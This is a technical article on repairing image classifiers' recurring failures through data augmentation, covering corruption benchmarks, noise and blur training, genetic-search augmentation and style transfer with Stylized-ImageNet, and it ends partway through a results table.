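# Data augmentation against known failure patterns in image classifiers

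## Failure patterns and what it means to repair them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "truck". Data augmentation adds transformed or newly made images, with known labels, to the classifier's training data. Engineers have done this since the 1990s, mostly by shifting, mirroring and cropping pictures to enlarge a small dataset. A narrower use is to correct a kind of mistake that the classifier is known to keep making. For example, if it keeps mislabelling foggy pictures, its developers can make foggy training pictures whose labels they already know and update the classifier with them.

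Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, developers start with random weights, run labelled pictures through it, measure with a loss function how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes over the data, called epochs, the network labels most of its training pictures correctly. To check whether it also labels new pictures correctly, developers hold back a random part of the labelled data as a test set. The share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly is its clean accuracy.

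### Why a classifier with a good test score still errs

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that a random split assumes training and test images come from the same distribution, so a good test score is evidence only about performance on similar images. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on the test set, where the error can be seen. A shortcut is harder to detect because it works on both sets and fails only on images collected differently.

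"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the toy example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on test pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the positions change. It had learned to use location, which predicted the right answer in every training picture. A real-world pneumonia detector failed in the same way. It did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and to rely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

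### Failure cases and failure patterns

A failure case is a single image that the classifier labels wrongly. A failure pattern is a property, such as motion blur or an unusual colour, that many failure cases share and that makes errors more likely. Geirhos and colleagues argue that many failure cases are connected in this way by underlying shortcuts. Repair depends on whether they are right, because fixing one error would not help with others if each were a separate accident.

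Some failure patterns involve corruptions, which are low-level changes to a picture's appearance that leave its correct label unchanged. Noise, blur, weather and compression are examples. A grainy photograph of a frog should still be labelled "frog". Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, describe corruptions as distortions of colour, texture or geometry that are typically free of high-level meaning.

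Other patterns concern what the picture shows. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) give the example of a cow on a beach, for which a commercial tagging service returned "water" and "beach" but not "cow". They also measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras that passing animals trigger. Their classifier mislabelled 19.06% of animal images from the locations it had trained on and 41.04% from new locations in the same region, with the same species in roughly the same proportions. To reduce the influence of the background, they cropped the pictures to the animal. The errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than twice as high. Lighting or camera type probably caused some of the errors, so "unfamiliar background" only partly describes this pattern.

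Rare attributes are the other common semantic case. Researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to train classifiers to tell blonde hair from other hair. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), a standard classifier averages 95.33% accuracy on CelebA but 44.89% on its worst group. This is probably because the training set has so few blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 1,387 training images of blond men and 22,880 of blonde women. Blond men make up under 1% of the training set, so a classifier could misclassify all of them and lose less than a percentage point of average accuracy. A subset like this, whose images share stated attributes, is called a slice.

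Repairing the two kinds of failure pattern requires different data. A few lines of code can add noise to any labelled photograph, any number of times, and the label stays valid, but code that simple can't turn a portrait of a blonde woman into one of a blond man.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the measurements of low-level patterns come from two test sets. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruption types, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10-C does the same to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small pictures in ten categories.

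| Group | Corruption types | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discreteness of light itself, bit errors |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, window panels, a camera that moves quickly or rushes towards the object |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting and object colour, stretched regions, upsampling, lossy compression |

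Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as its expected accuracy when a corruption $c$, drawn from a set $C$, hits each image $x$ with true label $y$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

On the benchmark this becomes a plain average over types and severities, the robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{15 \cdot 5}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} \text{accuracy on corruption } c \text{ at severity } s$$

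*DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) studies repair by style transfer, which redraws one image with the textures and colours of another. Its AllConvNet, a small network with a clean accuracy of about 93%, mislabelled 230,236 of the 750,000 images in CIFAR-10-C, which gives a robust accuracy of 69.3%. The same counts give an accuracy of 43.6% under Gaussian noise and 90.8% under changed brightness. A repair could therefore greatly improve accuracy on one corruption and barely change the average.

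Older papers often report the mean corruption error instead. It divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, a 2012 network, and averages the 15 ratios, so that AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate, scored 76.7. On a variant that first subtracts each network's error on clean images, it scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had raised accuracy in general but hardly changed how much accuracy networks lose when images are corrupted.

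Robust accuracies from different papers may not be comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra corruptions for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation), and some later work, such as *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025), averages over all 19 corruptions. The assumption that a corruption leaves the label unchanged is also weaker at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity five of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

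Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that huge collections of web images already contain blur and compression artefacts, so a high ImageNet-C score no longer shows that a model trained on them can handle new kinds of corruption. Large models still have trouble with common changes, however. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six industry-scale models against nine everyday changes, such as compression and brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust and that classification accuracy also dropped. The classifiers that Yu and colleagues repaired were trained only on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so the 15 corruptions are still new to them.

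### The repair problem

Repair means changing a trained classifier so that it handles a failure pattern and keeps its other abilities. Yu and colleagues state the problem with a classifier $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, and four sets of labelled images:

- $D_{\text{train}}$, the original training data;
- $D_{\text{clean}}$, an unaltered test set;
- $D_{\text{fail}}$, a small set of collected failure cases that share a pattern;
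- $D_{\text{held}}$, the held-out failures, which are failure cases of the same pattern that play no part in the repair.

The task is to use $D_{\text{train}}$ and $D_{\text{fail}}$ to raise accuracy on $D_{\text{held}}$ without lowering it on $D_{\text{clean}}$. In symbols, the repair looks for

$$\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim T(D_{\text{train}},\,D_{\text{fail}})}\ J\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

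where $J$ is the loss and $T$ is the recipe for making training examples out of the two sets. The formula is ordinary training apart from $T$, and methods of repair by augmentation differ mainly in what they put there.

Yu and colleagues ran each classifier on all 50,000 images of one corruption type, collected the ones it got wrong, drew 1,000 of those at random as $D_{\text{fail}}$ and held out the rest. For AllConvNet under Gaussian noise, that left 27,218 held-out failures. Under changed brightness there were only 4,614 failures in total, and here the difference between a failure case and a failure pattern matters more. A network with 93% clean accuracy gets about 700 of the 10,000 test images wrong at their original brightness, which makes about 3,500 errors over five severities. So roughly three quarters of the "brightness failures" are probably images that are hard to classify regardless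 of brightness.

The simplest method is to let $T$ return only $D_{\text{fail}}$ and fine-tune the classifier, which means continuing to train its existing weights on the collected failures. Yu and colleagues reject this because the set is small and lacks variety, so the network overfits and does poorly on clean images. The loss no longer includes any images the classifier used to get right, so training does nothing to preserve those answers. The set is also a skewed sample, because it contains only images the classifier got wrong.

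The mix of classes in a set of failures can be badly skewed. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-152 labelled nearly every image "bottle" under strong uniform noise. Its failures on such images would include cats, clocks and trucks but almost no bottles, because it labelled the noisy bottles correctly. Fine-tuning on those failures alone would reward the network for never answering "bottle". Testing on held-out failures would not reveal the damage, because they would also contain almost no bottles.

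Mixing the failures back into the full training set removes the worst of this, but it is not enough to repair the classifier. In one comparison, Yu and colleagues trained AllConvNet further on the original data plus 1,000 Gaussian-noise failures, using a generic augmentation that blanks out a patch of each picture. The network then labelled 6.5% of the held-out noise failures correctly, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

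### Four demands on a repair

A repair worth having meets four demands together.

1. It fixes held-out failures. Success on the 1,000 collected images could be mere memorisation.
2. It keeps clean accuracy. Even an unchanged figure can conceal new errors, meaning images that the classifier labelled correctly before the repair and wrongly after it, if as many old errors disappeared.
3. It does not worsen other failure types. This needs its own test, because networks treat as unrelated some corruptions that look much alike to people. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on images with salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white pixels) and tested it on uniform noise, it performed at chance level. They trained from scratch on the distorted images, which is harsher than most repairs, and a failure to help is not yet harm. Still, it is a poor basis for assuming that neighbouring abilities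 will look after themselves.
4. It costs less than full retraining, which means training again from the initial weights on all the data.

The first three requirements for a repair come from Yu and colleagues: it must reduce the target failure, preserve clean accuracy and avoid making other failure types worse. Their formula does not account for the resources used, and their training settings allow up to 500 epochs. The fourth requirement limits those resources, since "repair" would otherwise include discarding the classifier and building another. A developer could meet the last three requirements without reducing the target failure, simply by changing nothing.

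### Observed patterns and unknown ones

Augmentation can be targeted or general. In targeted augmentation, a developer who has seen the classifier fail on motion blur, for example, can add motion blur to the training images. General augmentation is for corruptions that nobody has identified yet. AugMix, for example, blends several randomly transformed copies of each image in the hope that training on this variety will also help the classifier handle unidentified corruptions.

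ImageNet-C is meant to measure general robustness, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on its corruptions and ask anyone who does so to say so clearly. Mintun and colleagues explain that once developers know the test corruption, they can simply apply it to the training set, and the model adapts trivially. Developers repairing a motion blur failure break this rule on purpose, which is legitimate because that blur is the problem they observed. A better score on motion blur is then evidence of improvement on motion blur, but little evidence of general robustness.

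In practice, the two aims overlap more than their definitions suggest. Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with one basic transformation at a time and tested them on motion blur, which none of the training schemes contained. Colour changes didn't help, but geometric changes such as shifts helped a lot, apparently because the training scheme overlays several shifted copies of a picture, which looks like blur. An augmentation designed for unknown corruptions can therefore target a particular one without its designers noticing.

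## Adding the observed corruption to the training images

If a classifier fails on noisy images, the most direct repair is to write the noise as a function, apply it to ordinary training images and continue training on the result. In the repair formula, $T$ takes a labelled image from $D_{\text{train}}$, either corrupts it or leaves it unchanged, and returns it with its original label. The developer uses the collected failures in $D_{\text{fail}}$ only to decide which function to write, not to train the classifier.

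### Writing a corruption as a function

The developer has to choose the type of corruption, its severity (one level or a range) and the share of training images to corrupt. The developer also has to decide whether to corrupt each image once and store the result, or to draw new random settings each time the image is used in training.

Additive Gaussian noise is the easiest case. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, add a random number to every value in the picture:

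$$x' = \text{clip}(x + \delta), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $x$ is the picture as a list of brightness values between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness), and $\delta$ holds one independent random number for each value. The standard deviation $\sigma$ sets the severity. Clipping raises negative results to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. For three grey pixels and one set of random draws, the arithmetic looks like this:

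| Original value | Draw from a standard normal | Result at σ = 0.1 | Result at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.6 | 0.14 | −0.10, clipped to 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.62 | 1.10, clipped to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1.30, clipped to 1 |

At the lower severity, the three pixels keep their order of brightness and most of their contrast. At the higher severity, the mid-grey and bright pixels both turn white, so the network has to recover the object from neighbouring pixels. Because the noise is drawn again on every pass, the network almost never trains on the same noisy image twice.

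If the developer corrupts a share $p$ of the images, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-p)\,J\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,J\big(f_\theta(\text{clip}(x+\delta)),y\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards the network for keeping its predictions on unaltered images, and the second for making the same predictions on noisy ones. Rusak and colleagues set $p$ to one half.

### Why unaltered images stay in the mix

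An early experiment on blur shows what happens without the first term. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) took VGG-16, a standard network at the time, trained on mostly sharp ImageNet photographs, and fine-tuned it for three epochs on various mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. They blurred pictures by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The weights form a disk for poor focus, a straight line for steady motion and a random curved path for camera shake. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. Radii are in pixels, for pictures with a shorter side of 384 pixels.

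| Test images | Before fine-tuning | Sharp + defocus radius 8 | Defocus radius 8 only | Sharp + defocus radii 2, 4, 6, 8 | Sharp + camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 91.0% | 16.1% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| Defocus, radius 4 | 81.5% | 85.4% | 67.0% | 89.4% | 87.8% |
| Defocus, radius 8 | 61.0% | 87.9% | 88.4% | 87.0% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 79.6% | 60.5% | 80.8% | 88.8% |
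| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.6% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 88.5% |

Three epochs of training on both sharp and blurred images recovered most of the accuracy lost to blur and hardly changed accuracy on sharp images. Leaving out the sharp images raised accuracy on the blur used in training by half a percentage point, but lowered accuracy on sharp images by 75 points. It also lowered accuracy on a milder version of the same blur.

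The loss of accuracy is sometimes larger. When Vasiljevic and colleagues ran the network on pictures enlarged to 512 pixels, fine-tuning on the range of defocus blurs lowered its accuracy on sharp images from 90.8% to 87.9%.

Repairing a failure seems to require corrupting only a small share of the training images. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), networks trained without blur reached only about 20% accuracy on strongly blurred test images. Blurring 10 to 20% of the training images raised this above 80%. Clean accuracy fell as the blurred share grew, slightly for weak blur, where it stayed around 92%, and sharply for stronger blur. Developers who want to preserve a working classifier's clean accuracy therefore have reason to start with a small share and raise it only if the failures persist.

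Vasiljevic and colleagues also tried deblurring the images first and leaving the classifier unchanged. They gave the deblurring program the exact blur function, which nobody would have in practice. On a subset of the radius-8 images, the original network scored 87.0% after deblurring, while the network fine-tuned on the range of defocus blurs scored 87.2% without deblurring. Deblurring took about four minutes per image. Evidently, the blurred images still contained most of the information the original network needed, and it had failed on them for lack of blurred training examples.

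Training on either mixture of sharp and defocused images lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur by nearly three points, as the bottom row of the table shows, probably because motion removes detail in one direction while defocus removes it in all directions. Training on camera shake, whose random paths vary much more, improved accuracy on every type of blur in the table. A developer who tested only on sharp and defocused images would have missed this drop and might have preferred the narrower defocus augmentation.

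### Disagreement over other corruptions

Researchers have disputed since 2018 whether training on one corruption helps with very different ones. That year, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with networks, training a separate ResNet-50 from scratch for each distortion on ImageNet pictures regrouped into 16 everyday categories. Each network beat human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second, on the distortion it was trained on. On the other distortions, it did slightly better than a normally trained network in a few cases and worse in others.

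Training on more kinds of image did not solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight kinds of image at once. Each training set included either uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise, but not both. Each network did well on the kinds of image it was trained on. On the noise left out, accuracy was 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

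Rusak and colleagues got a much more encouraging result two years later. They fine-tuned an ordinary ResNet-50 on batches that were half clean and half noisy, then tested it on ImageNet-C, both with all 15 corruptions and without the three noise types.

| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on Gaussian noise | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 29% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
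| Gaussian noise at the benchmark's own five levels | 76.1% | 67% | 49.2% | 45.2% |
| Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 only | 75.9% | 58% | 49.4% | 47.1% |

In the second and third rows, matching the benchmark's noise levels repaired Gaussian noise better, by nine points, while a single strong level helped more with blur, weather and digital corruptions. So a developer repairing an observed noise should copy its range of severities, and one hoping for wider benefits might do better with one well-chosen level. The 47.1% calls for some caution because Rusak and colleagues found the best $\sigma$ by comparing scores on ImageNet-C itself.

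The effects also varied by type of corruption, which the averages don't show. Training with noise at σ = 0.5 raised accuracy on frosted-glass blur from 27% to 38% and on pixelated images from 45% to 55%. Accuracy stayed at 39% on contrast changes and fell from 46% to 44% on fog.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from 2018. Training on Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy on impulse noise, a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, from 24% to 57%. Geirhos and colleagues had failed to get this kind of transfer between noises. Rusak and colleagues attribute the difference to the far stronger noise in the earlier experiments. But the 2018 networks also began from random weights, and the ones trained on a single distortion had no separate supply of clean images. When Rusak and colleagues started from random weights and trained with noise for 120 epochs, they got worse results than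 from fine-tuning. That suggests the starting point matters, though it doesn't show how much of the gap is due to it.

Recent work hasn't settled the dispute. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) trained separate copies of ViT-B/16, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches, on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise at one of three strengths. Each copy improved on new images with the kind of corruption it was trained on but barely changed on the other kind. Rusak and colleagues had used the full ImageNet training set and 30 to 90 epochs, so the wider benefit may require much more training on noise, or it may depend on the type of network.

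The background discussion in *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) still presents it as established that training on specific corruptions fails to generalise to unseen ones. The ResNet-50 results make that too strong as a universal rule, but it is a reasonable default for someone planning a repair, because in all these experiments the gain on the trained corruption is dependable and the gain elsewhere is not. Noise can still be useful alongside broader augmentation. In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to AugMix lowered error rates by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

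### Searching for the hardest version

Random settings spend much of the training time on versions of an image that the network already labels correctly. The alternative is to look for the version with the highest loss and train on that:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\rho \in S} J\big(f_\theta(t_\rho(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $t_\rho$ is the transformation with settings $\rho$, and $S$ is the set of settings that leave the label valid. Trying every setting for every image would take far too long, so a practical method can search only part of $S$.

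Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, borrowed an answer from software testing, where engineers mutate a program's inputs until something breaks. Their tool SENSEI uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a small population of candidate solutions and breeds new ones from the best. Each candidate is a list of settings, such as "rotate by 1 degree, shift by 2 pixels". The search runs alongside training:

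1. In the first epoch, the network trains on the original images, and SENSEI gives each image a random population of settings.
2. In every later epoch, SENSEI makes new candidates by changing one setting at random or by combining two parents. From "rotate by 1, shift by 2" and "rotate by −1, shift by −3" it could make "rotate by 1, shift by −3".
3. It applies each candidate to the original image, so that distortions don't pile up, and computes the network's loss.
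4. The network trains on the variant with the highest loss, and the high-loss candidates become the parents for the next epoch.

Gao and colleagues tested 15 networks on five datasets with a much stricter measure than ImageNet-C's robust accuracy. A test image counts only if the network labels all its transformed versions correctly. With rotation, shifting and shearing, normally trained networks averaged 4.8%. Random augmentation raised this to 65.8%, training on the worst of ten random variants to 75.3%, and SENSEI to 79.9%. So most of the improvement came from including these transformations in the training data, and SENSEI's genetic search added the last 4.6 points.

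Clean accuracy rose on four of the five datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, it fell from 92.8% to 89.5%. The search also takes a lot of computation, because ten candidates require ten additional evaluations of every image in every epoch. A variant of SENSEI that skips images the network already handles reliably took 25% less training time on average than the worst-of-ten method, but lost a point or two of SENSEI's advantage on most datasets.

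SENSEI is designed to run during the original training, so applying it as designed to an existing classifier would mean full retraining. Gao and colleagues compared it with a method closer to repair. They took trained networks, chose the highest-loss variant of each training image once, added these fixed variants to the data and trained for five more epochs. This reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10, against 70.7% for SENSEI, and was at least ten points lower than SENSEI on the other datasets. The comparison is only weak evidence that fresh variants work better than stored ones, because the networks also trained on the fixed variants for far less time.

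SENSEI's six transformations all alter geometry or lighting: rotation, shifting, shearing, zoom, brightness and contrast. The experiments test models on the same transformations used in training, so they don't show whether the method would help with noise, blur or weather.

Rusak and colleagues applied the worst-case idea to noise. They trained a second, very small network, the generator, to reshape Gaussian noise into whatever noise caused the most classification errors, while training the classifier to withstand it. They fixed the total amount of noise at about the level of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, since otherwise the generator could have caused errors just by obscuring the image. Half of each batch stayed clean, 30% carried the generator's current noise and 20% carried noise from earlier generators. They included the earlier noise to stop the classifier from forgetting how to handle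 it, and robust accuracy fell from 51.1% to 48.9% without it.

This raised robust accuracy by 1.7 points over plain Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5, but by only 0.6 points when the noise types were left out. For most repairs, these gains are small for the added complexity. Clean accuracy was 76.0%. A version whose noise could form clumps of up to three by three pixels did better on snow, with 39% against 35% for plain Gaussian noise, presumably because the clumps look a bit like snowflakes.

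A worst-case search can also greatly reduce accuracy if it targets the wrong kind of change. Ordinary adversarial training searches for tiny changes tailored to each picture. Rusak and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained this way had an accuracy of 29.1% on corrupted images, ten points below the normal network. In fog, it scored 5.8%, compared with 45.8% for the normal network.

### When nobody can write the function

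The blur and noise experiments used synthetic corruption for both training and testing. Vasiljevic and colleagues, for instance, trained on 10,000 camera-shake patterns and tested on different ones, but they made both sets with the same generator and parameters. The 88.8% in their table is therefore accuracy on simulated camera shake. As they acknowledge, their function blurs the whole picture evenly, whereas blur in a real photograph can vary with each object's distance and movement. A repaired classifier might do just as well on real shaken photographs, but a developer would need to test it on held-out failures from real use to find out.

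Weather is harder to reproduce faithfully with a hand-written function, because falling snow covers parts of an object and rain changes how surfaces reflect light. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares hand-written augmentation with models that learn the change from data, using traffic signs in simulated snow and rain, and argues that learned models can produce more realistic training images. Training such a model requires enough examples of the bad conditions, so the difficulty moves from programming to data collection.

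Developers often don't know which corruption caused the failures they observe. According to Yu and colleagues, they usually have a small number of failure cases after deployment, caused by unknown factors and possibly by several at once. Someone looking at a few dozen murky pictures may be unable to tell whether haze, a dirty lens or heavy compression caused the problem, and would have to guess which corruption function to write. In 2016, Vasiljevic and colleagues had already proposed, as future work, looking for ways to make networks robust using examples of distorted images, without a precise model of the distortion.

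## Style transfer with arbitrary styles

A developer who can't write a corruption as a function but has pictures that show it can use style transfer to apply it to other images. In the repair formula, $T$ redraws a labelled training image in the style of a second image and keeps the original label. Most researchers have used paintings as styles without targeting a particular failure, but a developer can also take styles from failure cases.

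### Content and style inside a network

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, showed that an ordinary image classifier already computes the information needed for style transfer. They used VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of the VGG-16 used in the blur experiments. Each layer applies a set of filters, which detect small patterns such as diagonal edges or patches of fur. A filter's outputs across the picture form a grid called a channel, and each number in the grid is an activation. $F^l_{ij}$ is the activation of filter $i$ at position $j$ in layer $l$.

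For the content of a picture, Gatys and colleagues take the activations in a high layer, which largely determine the objects and their arrangement but not the exact pixel values. For the style, they ignore position and record only which filters are active together:

$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}\,F^l_{jk}$$

If the filters for yellow and for curved strokes are both strongly active in the same places, their entry in $G$ is large, wherever those places are. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every filter leaves $G$ unchanged, so $G$ captures texture but not layout.

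To redraw a photograph $p$ in the style of a painting $a$, the method starts from an image $x$ of random noise and adjusts its pixels step by step to reduce

$$w_c\,L_{\text{content}}(p, x) + w_s\,L_{\text{style}}(a, x)$$

The first term measures how far the activations for $x$ are from those for the photograph. The second compares the $G$ matrices for $x$ with those for the painting in five layers. Gatys and colleagues point out that content and style can't be completely separated and that usually no image matches both perfectly. With a heavy weight on style, hardly any of the photograph remains visible, so in data augmentation the photograph's label can be wrong for the new image.

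The method is also slow because it runs a new optimisation for every picture. Huang and Belongie timed it at about 14 seconds for a 256 by 256 pixel picture in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017). At that rate, one graphics card would need about seven months to process the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet.

### Adaptive instance normalisation

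Huang and Belongie replaced the optimisation with one calculation per channel, adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN). It takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a channel over all positions, for the content image $x$ and for the style image $y$, and computes

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\left(\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}\right) + \mu(y)$$

Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for a photograph, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 for a painting. An activation of 3 in the photograph is one standard deviation above the mean, since $(3-2)/1 = 1$. AdaIN moves it to one standard deviation above the painting's mean, which is $3 \times 1 + 5 = 8$. Each position stays the same number of standard deviations from the channel's mean, which preserves the photograph's layout, while the channel's mean and standard deviation now match the painting's.

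The full system has an encoder $f$, which turns both pictures into channels, and a decoder $g$, which turns the adjusted channels back into a picture. The encoder is the first part of VGG-19, with its weights fixed, and the decoder is roughly its mirror image. Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. Their loss encodes the output picture again and penalises differences between its activations and the AdaIN result, and between its channel means and standard deviations and the painting's. The decoder isn't tied to any one painting, so it can handle styles that weren't in its training data.

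A strength parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 mixes the original and adjusted channels before decoding:

$$T(c, s, \alpha) = g\big((1-\alpha)\,f(c) + \alpha\,\text{AdaIN}(f(c), f(s))\big)$$

Here $c$ is the content image and $s$ is the style image. At $\alpha = 0$ the decoder produces an approximation of the content image, and at $\alpha = 1$ it applies the full style. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the activation in the example would be 5.5, halfway between 3 and 8.

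AdaIN took 0.027 seconds per picture, including the time to encode the painting, which cuts the time for ImageNet from seven months to less than ten hours. The pictures lose some quality because means and deviations describe a style more crudely than $G$ does, and Huang and Belongie concede that some of theirs are slightly worse than those from slower methods. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), which used style transfer to build datasets for robustness research, still rated the 2015 method's pictures as better, but that method took over a minute per picture, which made it impractical for large datasets.

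### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used AdaIN for data augmentation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They had found that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the filter-based kind described above, rely more on texture than people do. They tested both on pictures with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and a standard ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time.

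Classifying ImageNet pictures doesn't seem to require much knowledge of shape. A network modified to use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without relating one patch to another, still reaches a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%. To make such local cues useless, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet picture once, at $\alpha = 1$, in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. On the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the patch network reached only 10.0%, while a normal ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures reached 79.0%. That ResNet-50 also classified the conflict pictures by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

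The table shows how different uses of Stylized-ImageNet affected a ResNet-50. The last four columns give corruption errors on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Mean corruption error | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 76.7 | 79.8 | 74.7 | 56.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 77.3 | 71.2 | 88.8 | 79.0 |
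| Both together | 74.6% | 69.3 | 66.2 | 69.6 | 57.8 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 73.8 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Training only on stylised pictures lowered clean accuracy by 16 points and slightly raised the mean corruption error. Training on both stylised and original pictures lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points and reduced the error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, although the training data contained none of them. Errors rose slightly on the other two, zoom blur and brightness.

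In the last row, further training on ImageNet alone brought clean accuracy back to just above its original level but undid about 60% of the improvement in mean corruption error. A developer who ends a repair with ordinary training to recover clean accuracy could therefore lose much of the repair.

Geirhos and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet because this worked better than starting from random ones, so the method can improve an existing classifier. It takes a lot of compute, though, since 45 epochs on two datasets of equal size amount to 90 epochs on one, about as many as people commonly use to train a ResNet-50 from scratch.

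### Shape or variety

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the improvement to shape. They argue that noise, rain and snow easily distort local textures, while an object's shape stays relatively stable, so a network that relies on shape should withstand corruptions it has never seen. This would also explain why people cope so well with distorted pictures, but it doesn't fit the results for blur very well. Blurring removes fine texture and leaves large shapes visible, yet the network trained only on stylised pictures handled blur worse than the standard one. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to rely on sharp edges.

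Stylised training makes texture useless for predicting the label and also makes the training pictures far more varied. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two effects. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps (white outlines on black, or the reverse, with no texture), stylised edge maps, and several mixtures. Apart from the baseline, each network trained for 75 epochs on altered pictures and then for 75 more with ordinary pictures added. All of them reached about 87% accuracy on clean pictures.

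| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers on 100 conflict pictures | Texture answers | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

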